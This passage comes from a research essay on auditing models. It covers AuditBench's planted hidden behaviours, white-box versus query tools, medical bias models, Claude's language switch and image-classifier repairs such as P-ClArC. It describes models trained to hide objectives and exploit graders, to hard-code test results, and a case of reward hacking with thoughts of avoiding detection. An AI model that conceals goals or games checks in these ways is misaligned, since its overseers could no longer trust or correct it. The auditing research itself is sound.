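Descriptions can score well and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and co-authors report that the general theme is usually right but some details are invented, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a stricter test on a smaller model. When training began from deliberately implausible statements, the autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An auditor should therefore treat these descriptions as leads to check.

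### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic graders that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and the training data found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*), while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

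The result shows that people with extensive access can find a well-hidden fault. It doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped them, because the training data could have revealed the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model without its training data. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. This is better evidence for reading activations, though it comes from the method's developers and concerns a single planted fault.

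### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are hard to assemble and can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others are narrower, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

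The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using only examples of discreet answers for half of the models and also penalising revealing answers for the other half. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, this produced 56 models.

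As in Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, the auditor was a language model, here Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Using ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations.

The most successful tools did not look inside the models. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. Used directly, these tools left success at about 35%. When a second language model wrote varied batches of prompts for them, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. All three tools work without the weights,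 but an outside auditor would need the owner to grant more than normal access, because an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the average success of five such tools with that of conversation alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against disclosure | Change with white-box tools |
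|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet examples only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Penalty for revealing answers | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Discreet examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Penalty for revealing answers | Down 3.8 points |

The gain in the first row is real but modest, and scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. That figure is probably high partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviour. A model that has learned from documents about its own fault may well write similar documents when given raw text to continue. On the models in the last row, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 points.

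An internal explanation can suggest what to ask a model, as it did for a bias against regulating AI. On one model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in 8 runs, because it saw active features about AI governance and asked about specific policies until the bias appeared. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each raised it to 15 without access to activations.

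The agent often failed to use helpful evidence from its tools. In models that cheat on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools also misled the agent. Honesty steering, for example, adds a direction to the model's activations meant to make its answers more honest. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

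Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces in a model than a natural fault would. Some of the planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Only seven showed their planted behaviour both in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did.

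Another approach is to improve the model's answers about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to make models describe what they have learned, outperformed every white-box and query-based tool on AuditBench. *WaXup* (2026) also tests a method for training such self-reports on the AuditBench models. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to install an adapter. The altered model also differs from the deployed one, so she would have to test its statements on the original.

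### The same ten answers

AuditBench limited how much text the agent could write, but tool outputs didn't count towards the limit. An agent with a scaffolded tool could therefore see many more of the model's answers than an agent that typed every question itself. The number of answers, rather than how the tools obtained them, may explain part of the difference between tools.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to state their true rule as the reason for a decision. Others learned to state a false rule based on different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

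Every auditor saw the same ten cases and the model's decisions on them, plus at most one other source of information. A language model wrote its best guess at the rule, and another used that guess to predict the decisions in 90 new cases.

The equal budget matters because a white-box tool can only add what the auditor doesn't already know. Let *D* be the answers the auditor has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output and *Y* the model's decision on a new case *X*. If *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

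*A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

Here *I* is the amount of information *W* adds about *Y* for someone who already has everything else. If the model's answers give its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If one auditor had seen 50 answers and another only 10, *D* would differ too, and nobody could tell whether an advantage came from the tool or from the extra answers.

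The table shows the average accuracy of the predictions in per cent, with a margin of about 2 points on each figure. The logit lens translates activations partway through the model into the words they would produce if the computation stopped there.

| Added to the ten answers | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
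| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanation was true. False explanations did slightly more harm than good, but gradient attribution and relevance patching still helped in those cases. This matters for the fourth premise, because an owner with something to hide could train a model to give harmless-sounding reasons. An auditor with the weights would then still have leads from these two tools, which don't depend on what the model states.

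The advantage was small, however, and a simple program nearly matched it without reading any activations. The program averaged the predictions of many decision rules that fitted the ten answers, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. But it relied on being given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

Relevance patching did better at finding which facts the rule used, which matters more to an auditor who needs a lead than the exact thresholds do. On models without training in explanation, auditors with relevance patching had an F1 score of 78.4% for naming the right facts, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for auditors with the ten answers alone. The tool also helped most when answers were scarce. With only three answers, it raised prediction accuracy by about 10 points on models that gave no explanation or a false one, so white-box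 access can partly make up for a shortage of queries.

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added so little. Suppose a model's preference for "yes" is 2 × (low mileage) + 0 × (red paint). The model has read both facts, so its activations may represent both clearly, and a tool that lists what the activations represent would then show both. The gradient is 2 for mileage and 0 for paint, so it separates the fact that affects the decision from the one that doesn't. In Pando, scores from the gradient methods distinguished facts in the rule from facts outside it well, while scores from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance.

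### Biased medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, object that the training in Pando damaged the models. A released copy trained only to answer yes or no sometimes gave no reason when asked for one, and the quality of the copies' ordinary conversation had dropped to about 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 copies with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the copies that regained the most general ability. The damage may therefore partly explain Pando's poor results for some white-box tools.

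The researchers then planted biases that a medical model could plausibly pick up by accident. One group of models tended to choose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, another tended to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third tended to choose low doses for Asian patients. Training covered only the choice of answer, so any tendency to write out reasoning during the audit came from the original model. The researchers kept 163 models that reliably showed their bias.

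The auditor, another language model, received ten of the model's answers and could write its own patient cases. It was told that the model might be biased, but not how. A judge scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

Among the biased answers, the model's written reasoning cited the patient's race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. Without white-box tools, the auditor also found the race bias easiest to detect and the age bias hardest. It could largely rely on the model's reasoning where that often disclosed the bias, but did badly where it rarely did.

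White-box tools didn't make up for the weaknesses of asking. Honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and a relative of the logit lens all improved the audits for race, where asking already worked best. For age, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. In Pando, looking inside helped most when the model's explanation was missing or false, but the tools that helped there attributed a decision to parts of the input. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a tool in their medical audits, so the two results may not conflict.

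In one of the age audits, the auditor followed a false lead. A steered model mentioned lithium in a case where the patient was taking a different drug. The auditor suspected that the model linked bipolar disorder to lithium, and in one run it spent its whole budget on that idea. It never tested age, although it could have done so with queries alone, by changing a patient's age and asking again. Across all the audits without white-box tools, the auditor used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might well have needed less help from those tools.

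### A language switch in Claude

Developers' own reports include problems that nobody deliberately planted. Anthropic used activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and other internal methods when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for release in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of a user whose first language was not English, and identified that language well before the model began writing in it.

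In one conversation, the model answered in Russian, and the word "vodka" seemed the obvious cause. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This was consistent with the descriptions, which had mentioned Russian before the word appeared. The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that these data caused the fault, but replacing the word couldn't establish that by itself. A direct test would compare the model with a version trained without the malformed pairs.

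The explanation diagnosed this fault but wasn't needed to detect it, because anyone can see that a reply is in the wrong language. The explanation helped because the developer could search and correct the training data. A firm that rents the model through an online service could have reported the same symptom but couldn't have looked for the cause.

Anthropic also describes a case that is closer to a hidden tendency. When a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the descriptions of its activations included material about how to avoid detection. An output test could catch the cheating but would not reveal this material, which is also much harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same problem when they use the method to look for signs that a model represents a conversation as a test. They can't directly observe whether it does, so they made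 the test conversations more realistic to check whether the signs became rarer, and they did.

The paper's best intervention test used a poem. The autoencoder's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had represented the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or a similar rhyme about half the time. This shows that at least some descriptions concern information that affects the output, though a poem with an expected rhyme is an easy case.

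### Outsiders and open models

Researchers can examine other companies' models without permission when the weights are public. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did so with models including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another language model flag unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses.

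In one case, Gemma had to explain a short program containing a function that chooses random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the function didn't treat the inputs as a maximum and a minimum. Outsiders found this naturally occurring fault and confirmed it by intervention, using only queries. A full investigation cost one or two dollars, which almost any auditor could afford.

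Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether looking inside the model would have helped. They asked a language model to predict whether a proposed edit to a conversation would substantially change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same when they changed the predictor, the settings and the instructions.

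The tools usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Zhong and colleagues had found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders, which showed what a model represented but not what it used.

This negative result is more credible because it came from researchers who had reason to want the tools to succeed. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and Ong and Kantamneni were among the lead developers of natural language autoencoders. The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted faults, but that success may be weak evidence that they can find natural ones, perhaps because the narrow training used to plant faults leaves unusually clear traces.

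White-box access could still help in ways the test didn't cover. The test left out gradient attribution, the most successful approach in Pando, and didn't let the predictors change the activations. It also gave them the suspected cause in advance, whereas auditors often look inside a model because they don't have one. An activation reading could suggest an edit that nobody had thought of, as the descriptions of Russian speakers did for Anthropic's researchers.

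Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The models became substantially better at this, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Training them to explain the causes in their own words gave mixed results. For now, an auditor will probably learn more by asking a model a question with a checkable answer, such as whether renaming two inputs would change its reply, than by asking it why it gave that reply.

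## Acting on a finding without the right to retrain

The fifth premise of the debugging argument is that whoever finds a fault can act on it or reach someone who can. When Claude answered in the wrong language, Anthropic could search its own training data for the cause. A clinic whose skin classifier raises false alarms over surgical ink can't do that, and an outside auditor has even fewer options. Most published methods for repairing a model need access to its weights, and the most accurate ones train it further.

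### Who can do what

The table orders the possible responses roughly by the rights they require.

| Response | What it requires | Outside auditor | Deploying firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The finding and freedom to share it | Yes, unless the terms of access forbid it | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict inputs or settings | Control over how people use the model | Can recommend it | Yes | Yes |
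| Clean the input | Control over what reaches the model | Can recommend it | Yes | Yes |
| Change activations at run time | The weights and control of the running model | Only on a copy | If it runs the model itself and the licence allows | Yes |
| Edit or prune weights | The weights and the right to alter them | Only on a copy | If it has the weights and the licence allows | Yes |
| Retrain | The weights, suitable data and the right to alter the model | Only on a copy | Rarely | Yes |
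| Withdraw the model | Authority over the product | Can recommend it | Can stop using it | Yes |

A regulator may also have the legal power to order some of these changes. Withdrawal comes last because only the owner can withdraw a product for all users, although any clinic can stop using it.

The first three responses leave the fault in the model. The clinic can photograph moles before anyone marks them, and send patients who already have ink on their skin straight to a dermatologist. If a fifth of its patients arrive with ink, it loses the software's help with those patients. That loss is often acceptable, and the clinic needs nothing from the vendor.

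Cleaning the input can introduce new errors. Cropping out every copyright tag would stop Lapuschkin's horse classifier from mistaking a tagged car for a horse, but the classifier would also miss many real horses, because it relied on the tag to recognise them. The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP seemed to treat markings in the corner of some x-rays as evidence against the disease, so cropping them out would probably cause more false alarms.

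### Removing a direction from the activations

Anyone who has the weights can try to suppress the feature inside the network. Anders and colleagues, who found the watermarks and mannequin heads in ImageNet, developed a method for this called projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). It works in five steps:

1. Collect pictures of one class, some with the artifact (the unwanted feature) and some without it.
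2. Run them through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is *v*, which should represent the artifact.
4. Average the activations of the pictures without the artifact. Call the result *z*.
5. Insert a new step after the chosen layer that moves every activation to the same position along *v* as *z*.

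For an activation *x*, the new step computes

*h*(*x*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*x* + *vv*ᵀ*z* = *x* − (*v*·*x* − *v*·*z*)*v*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged, and *v*·*x* measures how far *x* lies along *v*. The first term removes the component of *x* along *v*, and the second puts back the amount normal for a picture without the artifact. The rest of the network then runs as before on *h*(*x*).

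Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to plasters and one to how irregular a mole is. Pictures without a plaster average *z* = (1, 2). If *v* is (1, 0), it points exactly along the plaster neuron. A picture of a very irregular mole with a plaster, (5, 7), becomes (1, 7). The same mole without a plaster is already at (1, 7) and stays there, so the plaster no longer makes a difference.

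Suppose the moles in the plaster pictures happened to be more irregular, so that those pictures average (5, 5). The difference between the two averages is then (4, 3), which scales to *v* = (0.8, 0.6). For the irregular mole without a plaster, *v*·*x* = 5 and *v*·*z* = 2, so the method subtracts 3*v* and produces (−1.4, 5.2). This removes some of the network's evidence about the mole, even though there was no plaster to correct for. With a plaster, the same mole becomes (0.04, 3.28), so the plaster still affects the result and the method removes even more of the irregularity.

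P-ClArC therefore assumes that everything else the network needs lies in directions perpendicular to *v*, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The new step also applies to every picture and class, including any class for which the feature is legitimate evidence.

### What the projection removed in practice

One of the ImageNet repairs went wrong in much the same way as the example. Some pictures of stoles have rounded corners, and all of those show the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC at a late layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners went up. At an earlier layer, it removed the corners correctly. In general, simple artifacts were easier to remove at early layers and complex ones, such as mannequin heads, at late layers.

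They also tried the method on a network that labels faces as male or female and had learned to associate shirt collars with men. The network was right about 94% of the time. For women, the repair at one late layer corrected 3.1% of the network's errors but reversed 0.9% of its correct answers. If 940 out of 1,000 women were labeled correctly before the repair, it would fix about two errors and introduce about eight. Overall accuracy fell, but this alone doesn't show that the repair failed, since a network that stops using a spurious feature should lose some accuracy on data where that feature helps. However, the relevance maps also showed that the direction, which came only from pictures of men, included uncovered ears and sometimes responded to a woman's long hair as if it were a collar.

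The plasters in the ISIC skin photographs are a more serious problem because they appear only beside one kind of harmless mole. A classifier that relies on them could label a melanoma harmless because the patient is wearing a plaster. To test P-ClArC, Anders and colleagues added the plaster direction to the activations of all the training photographs. At one intermediate layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96.

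The near-complete recovery is weak evidence of a repair, because the test added a direction and then removed the same one. It would have gone fairly well even if the direction had nothing to do with plasters. At the input layer, the direction did not meaningfully represent plasters, yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognise the problem and used relevance maps to check what each direction represented. At a late layer, the maps highlighted the plasters precisely. This is good evidence that the method suppressed the right feature, but they did not measure whether it improved the diagnosis of new patients.

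"Finding and Removing Clever Hans" describes P-ClArC as suppressing a feature, whereas true unlearning would let the network adapt its weights and learn to use better evidence. According to the paper, P-ClArC is not expected to make a model generalise better, but it can give a fairer estimate of how well the model would do without the artifact. An auditor with a copy of the weights could make this estimate even without the right to alter the deployed model.

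### Pruning when the fault is unknown

P-ClArC needs examples of the fault. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a trained model, checks its explanations on some data and finds nothing wrong. The model may still have a fault that those data don't trigger. Their method keeps the parts of the network behind the explanations the user has accepted and weakens the parts that the user's data hardly exercise.

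A simplified rule multiplies each neuron's output by *s*/(*s* + 0.1), where *s* is the neuron's average squared activation on the clinic's own photographs. Applying it doesn't require knowing what any neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to the shape of a mole, with *s* = 4, keeps 98% of its output. A neuron that responds to ink keeps only 9%, because the clinic's photographs contain almost no ink and its *s* is 0.01.

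This kind of pruning would suit the engineer in Adebayo's example, whose own knee x-rays never show the hospital tag that the network relies on. Explanations can't reveal that reliance to her, but pruning might still reduce it. The same rule would also weaken a neuron for a rare cancer missing from her data, and it would not weaken the ink neuron in a clinic where ink is common. The user also needs the weights and permission to change them.

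### Five repairs on scarce data

A repair is easiest with plenty of pictures in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, but a biased data set contains few of them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared repairs under these conditions. They used five image tasks:

- Squares: judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
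- Smiling: tell whether a person is smiling, with the boldness of an added watermark as the spurious feature.
- Blond hair: tell whether a person is blond, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17: detect breast cancer in tissue, with the colour cast from each hospital's equipment as the spurious feature.
- Follicles: classify the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the spurious feature.

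The follicle data were already biased. For each of the other tasks, the researchers drew sets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for choosing between repaired models. In one version of each set, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of images. This left two small groups of exceptions, such as smiling people with a faint watermark and unsmiling people with a bold one. In the other version, only one such group was small. Each small group had 8 images for training and 2 for choosing a model.

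The unrepaired networks did well on the usual measure, accuracy on held-out images. On Squares with two small groups, the network was right on 97.5% of the 200 held-out images, but on only 51.1% of a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, about the same as guessing.

Two of the five repairs, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), don't use explanations. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst. The other three repairs are P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). RR-ClArC estimates the same kind of direction as P-ClArC, but trains the network further with a penalty for responding to that direction.

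*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes CFKD. As in the dermatology audit, a generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the altered picture belongs to the new class. Suppose the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark has become bolder, though the mouth hasn't changed. The teacher labels the altered picture "not smiling", and it is added to the training data. After many such corrections, the training data contain many unsmiling people with bold watermarks, and further training teaches the classifier to rely on the mouth.

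The teacher needs to know the subject but not data science, and nobody has to name the spurious feature in advance. Bender and colleagues add that relevance maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size or colour and can't highlight the absence of a feature. An altered picture could show either. But judging the pictures takes a long time. Delzer and Bender generated four altered pictures for each original, or 4,000 for a set of 1,000. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about eleven hours. In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data served as the teacher.

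The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups with each group weighted equally regardless of size. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Task | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one small group | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
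| Smiling, two small groups | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one small group | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, two small groups | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, one small group | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, two small groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
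| Ovarian follicles (original data) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Explanation-based repairs generally did better than the other two, and CFKD did best in six of the nine rows. The mean of the nine results was 64.7% without repair, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD.

Three facts make CFKD's lead a little less convincing. Bender helped develop the method, and its teacher had learned from balanced data that the other methods did not have. DFR was also at a disadvantage, because its inventors recommend fresh data for retraining and here it had to reuse training images that the network had usually memorised.

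CFKD also failed on Camelyon17 with one small group. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong. They note that judging such images takes expert knowledge.

A model can improve clearly on average and still be unusable for some people. On Smiling with one small group, P-ClArC raised the average by 6 points, but the repaired network still misclassified about 86% of the worst group.

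For a clinic that can't retrain, the main limitation is that all five methods trained the network further, including P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues had designed to work without further training. The results are good evidence that explanations can guide a developer's repair, but they don't show how well P-ClArC would have worked if the researchers had only inserted the projection.

### Two images are not enough to choose by

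Four of the methods need labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. Real data sets rarely come with such labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups similar relevance maps. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares but produced no usable labels for blond hair, where gender was the spurious feature. In one set of smiling faces, it put 30 images into a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there.

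Even these labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups and the researchers had to plot the maps and draw the boundaries by hand. They already knew the fault, and doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. SpRAy had separated the horse tags much more easily, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag.

The second difficulty was choosing the best version of a repair. P-ClArC has many settings, such as the layer at which to insert the projection, and RR-ClArC has even more. The researchers kept whichever version did best on the held-out images, which usually included two from each small group. A network that classifies only 30% of such a group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If someone tries 50 equally bad versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both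 right is 99%.

Several choices in the study went wrong in this way. For blond hair with one small group, the held-out images led to inserting P-ClArC's projection after the first layer, but inserting it after the sixth gave the best test result. On Follicles, where the small groups were larger, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, while one that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have scored 81.1%. On the same task, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored 68.8%, worse than no repair.

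CFKD avoids group labels by measuring the share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the teacher accepts 120 out of 200, the score is 60%. A higher score suggests that the classifier changes its answers for the right reasons, but the score is only as reliable as the teacher's judgments.

### Checking a repair

The safest way to check a repair doesn't depend on the explanation that led to it. Anders and colleagues ran such a check on networks that had learned to associate a colour with a particular handwritten digit. They coloured the test images, and the networks repaired with P-ClArC classified them more accurately than the original networks did. As a control, they repeated the repair with a random direction, which lowered accuracy considerably. The improvement therefore came from removing the right direction.

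The clinic could do something similar with photographs of the same moles before and after marking. Suppose its classifier raises false alarms on 6 of 60 harmless moles without ink and 20 of the same 60 with ink. If the figures after a repair are 6 and 7, the repair has probably worked. If they are 20 and 20, the gap has closed only because the classifier now raises more false alarms on unmarked moles. The clinic also has to include melanomas, because a classifier that called every mole harmless would raise no false alarms with or without ink.

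The number of pairs matters too. If ink changed the answer for 5% of moles, there would be only about a 5% chance (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05) of seeing no change in any of 59 pairs. A clean result on 59 pairs therefore rules out an effect that large with reasonable confidence, while a clean result on two pairs rules out very little.

Paired photographs test only the feature the clinic already suspects, and a repair can make a network rely more on another feature. Suppose a score is 3 × ink + 2 × ruler + 1 × shape, where "ruler" refers to the ruler doctors lay beside suspicious moles. Removing ink raises the ruler's share of the total weight from one third to two thirds. Further training could make this worse, since the network might replace ink with the next easiest feature.

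Delzer and Bender found extra features of this kind by chance. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only with healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels for either feature, so they could not measure whether the repairs made the networks rely on it more. They leave open how well the methods would work with several spurious features at once. A checker should therefore repeat the search after a repair and test the model on data from a new source, such as another hospital, that was not used to choose the repair.

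### When the owner makes the change

Researchers made all these repairs on their own copies of a network. An auditor who wants to change a commercial product usually has to persuade its owner. Buolamwini and Gebru did so with *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They sorted photographs by gender and skin type and compared the error rates. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

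Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This comparison suggests that the audit prompted the improvement, although the companies also differed in other ways.

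The auditors exposed the fault without using explanation methods. They already suspected that skin type and gender would matter, and they needed only the programs' answers to show it. Relevance maps might have helped the companies, which could retrain their models, find the cause, but the auditors could make their case without knowing it.
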